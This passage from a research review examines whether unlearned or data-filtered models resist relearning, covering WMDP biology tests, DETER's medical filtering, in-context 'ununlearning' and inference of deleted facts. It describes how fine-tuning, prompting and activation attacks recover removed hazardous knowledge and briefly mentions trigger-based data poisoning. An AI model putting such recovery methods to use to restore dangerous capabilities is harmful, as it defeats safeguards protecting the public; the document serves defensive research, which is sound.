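But reteaching cannot explain every result. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and co-authors in which RMU reduced a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five retained examples raised it to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples cannot teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the model must still have held most of the knowledge.

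Researchers disagree about which fine-tuning text best recovers forgotten material. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) concluded that more relevant text recovers more. Their benchmark, BLUR, uses texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten material, none containing answers to the test questions, and scores how much of the original model's answers reappear. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the score on Harry Potter questions rose from 0.29 to 0.49 with a text about the main character and to 0.35 with one about wizards in general. Meaningless Latin filler left it almost unchanged.

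*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this ranking came partly from differences in the amount of training. The texts differed in length, so one pass through each gave the model a different number of updates. When each text was given the same number of steps and judged by its best score during training, the advantage of relevant text largely disappeared.

The next experiment tested whether sentence form mattered more than topic, using TOFU questions that asked for an author's full name. One attack fine-tuned the unlearned model on other questions about the same authors, some of which included the name. The other used questions asking for the names of authors in the retained data, and it consistently recovered more of the forgotten names. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first attack recovered none, while the second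 recovered some after only a few updates. Rewriting the forget set in varied sentence forms before unlearning suppressed this recovery. An attacker may therefore need only questions of the right form, with no information about the forgotten authors.

Comparisons with retraining are rarer. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models and a retrained model on the TOFU forget set. Its own uncertified method slowed relearning more than older methods did, but the retrained model was still more resistant. This kind of test can show differences in relearning speed, but the attack also teaches the deleted facts. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) also used the forget set in one of their tests. One pass through it restored accuracy to about 77% for some methods, close to the original 79%. They also found one case of targeted forgetting that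 seemed irreversible, but there is no proof that it is, and a different attack might still succeed.

### Erasing a person's data and removing a capability

A phone number that someone asks a company to erase is similar to the random secret. If F contains every record of the number and the certificate has a small δ, no amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text will reliably bring it back. The certificate does not cover copies on other websites or in the retained data, and it limits an attacker's chances only as far as the number is hard to guess from the person's other details. These conditions are often realistic for an unusual name, a private address or an account number. Bogen and colleagues note that a GDPR deletion request may have nothing to do with suppressing a model's outputs, so the retrained model is a reasonable standard for it.

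A laboratory that wants to stop an open-weight model from helping with weapons has to remove knowledge that is much more connected. To get nearly independent WMDP questions, Deeb and Roger removed those that tested skills or relied on the same facts as others. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and computer-security questions. Their filter was deliberately strict, and most of the questions it removed did not overlap with others, but they say a test like theirs could not be built for a capability such as coding.

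A certificate may still protect some hazardous details, as it does secrets. If F contains the only record of an unpublished laboratory measurement, a certificate can protect the exact number from an attacker who cannot guess it. It does not protect the number if the attacker can repeat the measurement or get the result another way.

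## Why can a retrained model still acquire the removed capability?

The points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8) lie on the line y = 2x. A least-squares fit, which chooses the line with the smallest total squared error, gives a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0. Someone then asks the model's owner to delete (3, 6). The owner discards the old line and fits a new one to the other three points. Those points also lie on y = 2x, so the new line is identical and the model still predicts 6 at x = 3.

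Refitting the line without the deleted point is exact unlearning, because the new fit never used that point. But the refitted line still predicts the deleted value, 6, so anyone can recover it without fine-tuning. If the owner tilted the line to avoid predicting 6, the model would no longer match the refitted one, and the exact unlearning guarantee would fail.

A retrained model can still acquire the removed capability when training is random. A certificate limits how far the unlearned model's success rate can differ from the retrained model's, but it doesn't limit the retrained model's rate, which depends on the retained data and the training method. If retraining always produces a model that can do some task, the unlearned model can do it with probability at least 1 − δ, however large ε is.

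Deleting a point changes the fit more when the point breaks the pattern. If the third point had been (3, 10), the line fitted to all four would have had a slope of 2.4 and predicted 7.2 at x = 3. Refitting without that point brings the prediction back to 6, and 10 can't be inferred from the other points. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, measure this difference with a score introduced by Vitaly Feldman. The score is the probability that a model gets an example right when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. The point (3, 6) scores zero. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, because a model would hardly ever give that answer unless it had trained on that example.

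Triantafillou and colleagues call the usual guarantee "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept. In their illustration, the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still classifies the circles correctly, because the retained data contain many other circles, but it misclassifies the star.

### Copies left in the retained data

If a developer draws the forget set too narrowly, copies and paraphrases stay in the training data, and the retrained model learns from them. Bogen and colleagues give a real example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It never trained on unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but its training data included freely licensed photographs that people had taken of Mickey, at Disney World for instance. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model draws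 a recognisable Mickey.

Yoon and colleagues argue that this kind of result is not a failure of unlearning, because if the retained data contain the information, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to use it. A developer who still wants the model to withhold the information needs a policy on outputs, which a comparison with retraining cannot provide.

Finding every copy is hard even when the request is clear, because training sets are rarely organised by person or work. Bogen and colleagues point out that if a woman asks a company to remove her photographs, someone has to decide whether that includes family pictures, or street scenes where she is in the background. The company then has to search the dataset with software that makes mistakes.

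Filtering training data can miss some of the information it is meant to remove. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter language model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The forget set was, in effect, everything written since. They filtered the corpus with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of the model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Developers who filter out a topic face the same problem, and they cannot use publication dates to identify what to remove.

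### Facts the model can infer

Even a perfect search for copies would miss facts that the training data never states. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which a model receives explicitly during training, from latent information, which is absent from the training data but which the trained model can derive from patterns it learned there. For example, one document might mention that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The inference that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent information, and it may be false, since he might join by video. Developers can delete only observed information, because latent information is not in the dataset. Concepts such as Spiderman and skills such as mathematical reasoning are more complex combinations of observed and latent information.

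Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models draw such conclusions during training. They gave five well-known cities, including Paris and Lagos, random labels such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between these hidden cities and others identified by name. One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the named one, so no single document identifies the hidden city, but several together do. The named cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures memorised in pretraining.

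Each model saw about 5,000 examples per city. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named it correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuning runs. They also assigned an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. To answer the food question, a model has to identify the place and then use what it already knows about it.

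A test with coins required evidence from many more documents. Each model was trained on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models did not estimate the exact bias accurately, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave the answer 0.8 a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. That difference was enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

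When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, without letting the model reason step by step, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed the city and coin tasks. So the models had probably worked out the hidden values during fine-tuning, not by recalling the examples when they answered. The city's name did not appear in the training data, so an auditor who searched for it would have found nothing to delete.

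Treutlein and colleagues tested models under favourable conditions. They built each dataset around a few hidden facts and supplied thousands of clues, while a real corpus scatters its clues among irrelevant documents. Results were also unreliable on harder problems. Models that had inferred two arithmetic functions separately beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one to the output of the other. The researchers thought it unlikely that the models of the time could make dangerous inferences of this kind. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and both models are now several generations old.

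Later experiments found that models also infer general traits from narrow examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes one in which Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models to choose risky options, and the models then described themselves as risky in some circumstances. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises another experiment by Betley and co-authors, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave as though it came from that century. Deleting every description of a trait may therefore leave enough examples to teach it.

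A retrained model can sometimes deduce a deleted fact from the retained documents. For example, the deleted fact might be that Ana and Ben have the same father, while retained documents name Carl as the father of each. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) would call deleting only the fact itself superficial unlearning. Its stricter standard, deep unlearning, requires that no set of logical rules can derive the deleted fact from the retained ones. A retrained model need not meet that standard, because retraining leaves out only the documents in F.

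Tests of deduction have mostly used uncertified methods. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) asked unlearned models questions that approach a removed fact through different chains of reasoning, and found that the fact could often leak. Questions that took several steps sometimes recovered it more easily than direct ones. Some of this leakage may come from traces of F, so the results do not show how much a retrained model would deduce.

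### Skill that makes the content quick to learn

Retained data can make removed content easier to relearn by narrowing down the possibilities, even when they neither contain nor imply that content. Suppose a model is retrained without any of the four points on y = 2x, and the retained data establish only that the line passes through the origin. An attacker who supplies the single point (3, 6) fixes the slope and restores the prediction at every other x. Without that constraint, the attacker would need two points.

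*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even exact unlearning cannot stop a model from helping with a forbidden task, because of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to carry out a task from a description or examples in its prompt. The paper illustrates this with six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. In this example, something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops.

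If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model, the model still has the features that make up the concept, such as stripes, because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Similarly, a model that has never seen the word "bomb" may still work out a recipe if a user describes a substance with the right properties and the model has kept enough chemistry. "UnUnlearning: Unlearning Is Not Sufficient for Content Regulation in Advanced Generative AI" calls this "ununlearning".

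No method, including exact unlearning, can remove a concept more thoroughly than never training on it. If a model that never trained on tigers can reason about them after one sentence of prompting, so can any model equivalent to it. The certificate remains valid when the model is prompted, because prompting is just another computation on its weights.

Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiment to test their argument, and they accept that a description is not enough for every task. They conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and outputs. A company that runs its own model can add filters, though they will be imperfect. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without a filter.

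An experiment by Levine and colleagues gives some idea of how much a prompt can help when the missing subject is far from everything the model learned. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text short Python programming problems, with randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to a program in the prompt. Models of the same design trained on web text did far better. Scores rose slowly as the models grew.

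A prompt can restore some of a skill even when the training data predate the whole field, but only a little. This weakens the argument against unlearning as a defence when the developer removes nearly everything related to a subject. By contrast, a model that has lost only the documents on one weapon still has the neighbouring chemistry, biology and engineering, which a text from 1930 could not have taught it. Open-book tests and fine-tuning runs on filtered models measure how quickly the removed knowledge returns.

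Unlike prompting, fine-tuning stores the new material in the weights, so an attacker can use far more text than fits in a prompt and does not have to supply it again with each question. The retained skills help in the same way with either method.

### How much of a capability comes from the forget set?

Yoon and colleagues argue that the definition of unlearning rules out lingering capabilities. If training on F gave the model a capability, a model equivalent to one retrained without F must lose it. Their example is a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model and later has to unlearn them. The unlearned model should lose both the ability to repeat those solutions and any improvement in reasoning they produced. A model that refuses to answer the original questions but keeps the improvement has not unlearned the solutions.

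This is correct, and tests that check only whether the model repeats the forget set miss it. But Yoon and colleagues add that the unlearned model must lose the capability only to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much of a capability is missing from a model retrained without a particular set of documents.

One measure of this is the probability that a model trained on D has the capability minus the probability that a model trained on D\F has it. The difference can be close to 1 for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that make the model misbehave when it sees a trigger, because the model can't learn the trigger from the rest of the corpus. For the four points on y = 2x, the difference is zero if F is any one or two of them, since the remaining points still determine the line. The pair (1, 2) and (2, 4)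 and the pair (3, 6) and (4, 8) therefore each contribute nothing by this measure, although the model learned the line entirely from them. Similarly, a capability that many documents support can survive the deletion of any one group of them.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) provides evidence that reasoning has this kind of broad support. It estimates how strongly individual pretraining documents influenced a model's answers to factual questions and to mathematical reasoning questions. For reasoning questions, each document usually had much less influence relative to the amount of information in the answer, and the model drew on a more general set of documents. Documents that influenced the answer to one reasoning problem also tended to influence the answers to others of the same type, which suggests that the model learned procedures from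 them. Whether a random sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens included the most influential documents depended more on chance for factual questions than for reasoning questions.

These influence estimates are indirect evidence of what a retrained model would lose. They fit the idea that deleting a modest set of documents can remove a fact but will rarely remove a skill. A model retrained without the unauthorised solutions might well solve fewer problems, but it would still have learned mathematics from textbooks and other retained sources, and new worked solutions could help it regain the lost performance.

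What a forget set contributes to a model also depends on the rest of the training data. Radić and colleagues show that different datasets can produce the same trained model and yet require very different models after the same deletion. For example, the least-squares slope of a line through the origin is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². The points (3, 9) and (3, 3) give a slope of 2, and so do (3, 9) and (9, 17). Deleting (3, 9) leaves a slope of 1 if the other point was (3, 3), and about 1.9 if it was (9, 17). The trained line and the deleted point are therefore not enough to determine the correct slope after deletion.

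A single comparison can also mislead. Bogen and colleagues consider a company that answers a copyright claim by arguing that its model would have drawn much the same picture without the plaintiff's work. Retraining a model without the work may not settle the question, because copies or works derived from it may remain in the data. Outputs also vary between retraining runs, so a single run is weak evidence either way.

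Even when F accounts for a capability completely, the reply covers only what the unlearned model can do at release. A model that lacks a capability may still acquire it from a few examples, just as one point was enough to change the line through the origin to y = 2x. Rosati and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which recovery takes one step.

### The cost of a larger forget set

A developer can respond by adding more examples to F. Triantafillou and colleagues define the target for removing a concept as a model retrained without any example of it in the training data. If F already contains all of those examples, this target is the same as the model retrained without F, and the usual guarantee covers the concept too. They acknowledge that developers may be unable to list every example, and that a sample does not determine the concept it came from. For example, a handful of pictures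 could represent Spiderman or superheroes in general.

A larger forget set does help against copies. Removing facts that imply the target also helps against inference, though each removal loses some true information. In the example of Ana and Ben, the developer could delete either the document about Ana's father or the one about Ben's, and the target gives no reason to prefer one over the other. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning* therefore looks for a minimal deletion, which blocks every deduction while keeping as many other facts as possible. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing back from the target to find which supporting facts to remove. This is manageable for family relationships, which follow a few explicit rules, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for deriving a dangerous procedure from general biology.

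Unlearning does the most damage to a model's other abilities when the developer tries to remove the general knowledge that lets it learn the target quickly. To keep a user from teaching the model what a tiger is by defining it again, the developer would have to remove the concept of stripes or size, and the model would then get zebras wrong. Bogen and colleagues note that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would probably be excessive. To ensure that a model never draws Spiderman, a developer might have to remove comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

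Levine and colleagues measured how much a very large deletion hurts performance by training a second model, with the same design and compute, on modern web text. The pre-1931 model did about as well as this one on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy but clearly worse on knowledge. Excluding questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930 roughly halved the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from poor scans, since models learned much less efficiently from machine-read text than from human transcriptions, so the comparison may overstate the harm from the deletion itself. Even so, few developers would accept a model without modern science in order to make weapons knowledge harder to relearn.

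A larger forget set also weakens any certificate derived from a limit on each record's influence. Adding thousands of loosely related documents to the set could produce a less capable model with a guarantee that rules out almost no attacks.

The trade-off in removing data is most favourable when the content is compact and has few other uses. Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example of what a developer could reasonably remove from a dataset. If the retained data do not imply the structure, a retrained model will not contain it, and the developer loses little else. An attacker who already has the structure can still put it in a prompt, and the model can use its remaining knowledge of biology to help interpret it.

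## How well do retrained models resist relearning in experiments?

A certified model with a small ε resists relearning about as well as a retrained one, but only experiments can show how well retrained models resist it. The most direct test is to retrain a model without the forget set and then attack it. This is practical mainly for small models, and researchers have done it with image models. For language models with billions of parameters, they have instead attacked models trained on filtered data. Two of these studies seem to disagree. The filtered models in one resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, while those in the other caught up with an unfiltered model on medical text after two or three steps.

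### Small image classifiers

Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Their forget set was 500 of the 5,000 airplane images. They retrained the network without these images, and separately ran nine existing unlearning methods on the original network. They then ran the relearning attack on every model, fine-tuning it for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the retained images plus 0, 10 or 100 from the forget set.

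The outcome depended on which airplane pictures they deleted. They sorted the pictures by how easily a model can label them without having trained on them. When the forget set held the easiest, most typical airplanes, the retrained model labelled almost all of them correctly before any attack. Deleting airplanes at random gave nearly the same result, because most pictures in a class are typical. An attacker then has almost nothing to recover, just as deleting (3, 6) from a set of points on the line y = 2x leaves the prediction at x = 3 unchanged.

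They therefore concentrated on the most atypical airplanes. The retrained model recognised just under half of them, and fine-tuning on the retained pictures barely changed that figure. Several unlearned models also scored about 50% immediately after unlearning. Two of them were produced by SCRUB, which pushes the network's predictions on the forget set away from the original predictions, and Circuit Breakers, which scrambles the network's internal activations on the forget set. Fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone brought both models to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning did not help the retrained model, so the unlearned models must have kept the deleted information in their weights.

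When the attacker added deleted airplanes to the fine-tuning data, the retrained model's accuracy rose slightly, presumably because training on some odd-looking airplanes helps a network a little with others. In another test, the forget set held 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. The retrained model scored very low on them, and even 100 relearning examples did not raise its accuracy. As with random secrets, learning some atypical pictures from different classes does not help with the rest.

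The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and with a network about twice the size. On Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, the retrained model labelled 67.5% of the atypical deleted photographs correctly before the attack, 63.5% after fine-tuning on retained photographs, and 64.2% when the attacker also had ten of the deleted ones. For SCRUB, the figures were 85.7%, 93.4% and 94.2%.

Siddiqui and colleagues also designed methods that move the weights far from their original values, and these resisted relearning better. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained data. It resembles the noisy fine-tuning that Koloskova and colleagues certified, but it has no proof. On Imagenette, this model reached 78.9% after fine-tuning on retained photographs, well below SCRUB's 93.4% but 15 points above the retrained model. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs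 was lower than the retrained model's. Across the study, the methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest test accuracy.

A comparison of weights suggests why the retrained model behaves differently. When Siddiqui and colleagues gradually blended the original network's weights with those of the retrained one, the intermediate blends performed badly, even though both networks had started from the same random weights. Blending the original network with the SCRUB model caused no such drop in performance, so SCRUB had left the weights in the same region as the original's, from which a little fine-tuning could restore the old behaviour.

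A simple membership inference test based on each model's loss did not detect this difference. Loss is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability. The test was right 52.2% of the time for the retrained model and 51.6% for SCRUB, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor relying on it would have judged SCRUB as good as retraining, although fine-tuning the SCRUB model on retained data brings back almost all of the deleted labels.

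The attacker in these experiments is unusually weak, however. Fine-tuning on retained pictures adds no new information, so a model that lacks the deleted labels cannot learn them this way. Someone trying to restore hazardous knowledge would fine-tune on textbooks and papers.

### Image generators

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, compared relearning in unlearned and retrained variational autoencoders, which learn to turn short lists of random numbers into images. For MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, they used a model with 0.6 million parameters and removed the digit 1. For CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of faces, they used a model with 8.7 million parameters and removed faces labelled male.

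Their method continues training on the retained images and penalizes overlap between the weight updates that would help with retained images and those that would help with forgotten ones. They counted unlearning as complete when a classifier found the forgotten class in no more than 2% of newly generated images. On CelebA, the share of generated images containing the forgotten class fell from about 29% to below 2% within five training steps on average.

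They then let the unlearned models relearn the forgotten class and compared them with models trained on the retained images alone. On MNIST, the unlearned model regained the digit more slowly than the retrained one. On CelebA, the unlearned model regained male faces faster, so its weights still held information about them. Both unlearned models had passed the 2% test, so passing it could not have predicted the difference.

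Mandal and Gottwald read the MNIST result as a sign that unlearning had worked. The result does show that the model had no head start in relearning, so the model meets the relative standard in this test. But slower relearning also departs from exact unlearning, though a developer worried about relearning would welcome the difference.

### Filtering as a stand-in for retraining

If F is exactly the set of documents that a filter removed, a filtered model is very nearly a retrained model, because the developer trained it from scratch on everything else. The remaining difference is that developers usually train filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, went through their filtered corpus slightly more than once to reach the same total.

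But a developer who wants to remove bioweapons knowledge means F to include every document that teaches it, and filtering only approximates exact unlearning of that larger set. Documents that the filter misses make relearning easier, because the model has already learned from them. Harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake may make relearning harder, because the model then also lacks related knowledge that would have helped. A filtered model can therefore be easier or harder to attack than a true retrained model, and it is hard to know by how much.

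*DETER* removed medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It used a language model to label 50,000 pages and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier ranked every page by medical content, and *DETER* deleted the highest-ranked pages until it had removed 20% of the corpus. On a test sample, this caught 99% of the medical pages, but only 45% of the removed pages were medical. A stricter threshold, chosen to balance the two kinds of error, would have left 15% of the medical pages in the data.

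A filter that misses only 1% of medical pages still leaves a lot of medical text in the training data. The figures suggest that medical pages make up roughly 9% of the corpus, assuming they are about as long as other pages. At that rate, a model trained on about 20 billion tokens will still train on about 20 million tokens of medical text, which is about 200 times as much as an attacker later needed to bring the largest filtered model to parity.

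Before any attack, the largest filtered model was also clearly worse than the unfiltered one at questions on biology, a related subject, but hardly different on general questions. *DETER* cites a study by Shilov and co-authors that found that a model's loss on the target subject drops quickly when even a few target documents get through the filter.

### Filtered models and biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion were a mixture with more instructional and specialised material, including science. The researchers aimed to remove the kind of knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test, such as how scientists engineer viruses in a laboratory.

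The researchers built a list of blocked terms by asking a language model to extract specialised keywords from papers in the biology corpus published with the WMDP benchmark. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the general documents and 9.36% of those in the final mixture. In a weaker version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final mixture and kept nearly half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that mixture. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

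Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original WMDP biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared 1,076 questions in "cloze" form, in which the model never sees the list of options and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer separately.

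Before any attack, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% on the multiple-choice questions and 36.3% on the cloze questions. The strongly filtered model scored 35.4% and 24.4%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filtered model showed no sign of the knowledge on the cloze questions. Its better multiple-choice score may reflect test-taking shortcuts that survived the screening.

For the main attack, they fine-tuned the models for two passes through the WMDP biology corpus, or 305 million tokens. This is a strong test in one sense, because the corpus contains papers that the benchmark's creators used to write their questions, so the attacker was teaching the removed material itself. They ran the attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

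The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best methods that modify a model after pretraining. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which is unrelated to biology, did not raise the filtered models' scores. The same fine-tuning quickly undid Circuit Breakers, which the researchers had applied to the unfiltered model. This agrees with the results of Siddiqui and colleagues, in which retained data restored what an uncertified method had hidden but did not teach it to a model that had never learned it.

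One attack did raise the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on cloze questions. The researchers optimised small changes to a model's internal activations so that it would answer a set of practice questions correctly, then tested it on others. They suspect that the changes taught the model shortcuts for multiple-choice questions.

The experiment left little room for relearning to show up. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original benchmark, so even that model knew little. To match it, the strongly filtered model would need to gain about eight points on the multiple-choice questions and 12 points on the cloze questions. The researchers also warn that their results give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that other attacks would probably do better.

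They think a real attacker's main difficulty would be getting the data. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. But WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would probably be harder to assemble.

### When the answer is in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues, with the help of another language model, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The model saw only the question in the "closed-book" version and also saw the abstract in the "open-book" version.

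The filtered models did well on the open-book test. They lacked the facts but could still read a biology abstract and use it, as Shumailov and colleagues had argued an exactly unlearned model could. Circuit Breakers disrupts the processing of biology text, so a filtered model to which the researchers had also applied it could not make good use of the abstract. This combination held up against open-book prompting and fine-tuning when the researchers tried each attack separately.

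Every model answered the questions after the researchers fine-tuned it on biology papers and then gave it the abstract, whatever combination of defences they had used. Fine-tuning had presumably undone Circuit Breakers, leaving a filtered model that could use the abstract. The harm from open-book prompting may be limited, since a person who has found the right document can also read it without a model. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about models that search the web.

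Filtering also seems to prevent the relearning of knowledge better than the relearning of bad behaviour. Maini and co-authors trained models on data from which they had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked these models by fine-tuning, the models did not consistently resist better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspects that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, whereas scientific facts come from a small subset of documents that a filter can find. If so, a developer who exactly unlearned all toxic text could expect little resistance to fine-tuning that makes the model toxic again.

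### Filtered models and medical papers

*DETER* reports much faster relearning. The researchers trained language models with 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At each size, they compared an unfiltered model with a filtered one and with several additional defences. The attacker then fine-tuned each protected model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The researchers counted how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to match the unfiltered model on PubMed papers that the attacker had not seen.

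One defence applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining. Another was token filtering (Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, 2026), which hides individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. The last defence suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, the researchers ran one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. The table gives tokens to parity in millions, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

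| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so an attacker needed only two or three steps to bring the largest filtered model to parity. RMU added about one step. At the largest size, the researchers hid 20% of tokens in the token-filtered model instead of 15%, which may explain some of its gain. According to *DETER*, Rathi and Radford also found that token filtering becomes more effective as models grow.

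Relearning took 20 times as much fine-tuning after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone, but still only about 51 steps, or 0.010% of the pretraining tokens. Suppression uses gradient ascent on the removed documents, so a suppressed model is no longer a stand-in for a retrained one.

The filtered column is the most relevant to exact unlearning. If a developer took the unfiltered 1,030-million-parameter model and exactly unlearned the documents that the filter removed, an attacker would need about 0.10 million PubMed tokens to reach parity. Certified unlearning with a small ε could not raise that figure much. We don't know how much the figure varies between retraining runs, because the researchers pretrained each model only once. Their three fine-tuning runs differed only in the order of the PubMed data.

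To make the attack strong, they tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, and kept the one that reached parity fastest for each model and run. The attacker also used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) as in pretraining, because a mismatch slows fine-tuning. When they used a different optimiser for both pretraining and attack, the 113-million-parameter filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens instead of 0.13 million.

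### Why the two filtering studies seem to disagree

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many tokens as the one that brought the largest filtered model in *DETER* to parity. The table lists several differences between the studies that could explain this.

| | Biology study | Medical study |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 113 million to 1,030 million parameters |
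| What the filter removed | 8.42% of general documents, by keyword | 20% of tokens, by a classifier's ranking |
| Attack data | 305 million tokens of biology papers | PubMed papers, as many tokens as parity required |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | The fastest of a range, usually 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Score | Accuracy on questions about specific facts | Loss on unseen medical papers |

The scores probably explain most of the gap. Loss on a paper averages over every token in it, including ordinary English and scientific phrases that the filtered model already knows. Before the attack, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so on average it gave the correct next token about 81% of the probability that the unfiltered model did. A few fine-tuning steps could remove such a small difference without teaching the model much medicine.

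The target was also easy to reach because the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, and the researchers measured its loss on PubMed without fine-tuning it. The attacker's model was first fine-tuned on PubMed papers, so it could make up for missing medical knowledge by learning the style and layout of journal articles.

*DETER* contains direct evidence for this explanation. It also measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical exam and consumer-health questions. Before the attack, the 521-million-parameter filtered model's loss on these answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. When fine-tuning had brought the filtered model to parity on PubMed text, the difference was 1.54, so it was no better at medical questions than before. The two smaller filtered models showed the same pattern. RMU had raised the 521-million-parameter model's difference to 5.35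 before the attack, but at parity it was down to 1.63, close to that of filtering alone.

Tokens to parity therefore measures how soon a model can predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered one, and it can greatly understate the training needed to restore a model's ability to answer medical questions. The filtered models in *DETER* had not improved at answering those questions after a few steps, which is consistent with what O'Brien and colleagues found over a much longer attack. *DETER* also extended its attack on the two largest models, to 16 million tokens for the largest. By the end, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered model, but no longer worse than the token-filtered one.

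The learning rate may make the biology result look stronger than it is. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.00002. In *DETER*, filtered models pretrained with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, relearned fastest at 0.0005, a rate 25 times higher. At the next lower rate tested, they took longer to reach parity or never did. Larger models often need smaller learning rates, so 0.0005 might ruin a model with 6.9 billion parameters. But at a rate well below the best one, a model can look resistant when it is only learning slowly, and more steps do not necessarily make up for this.

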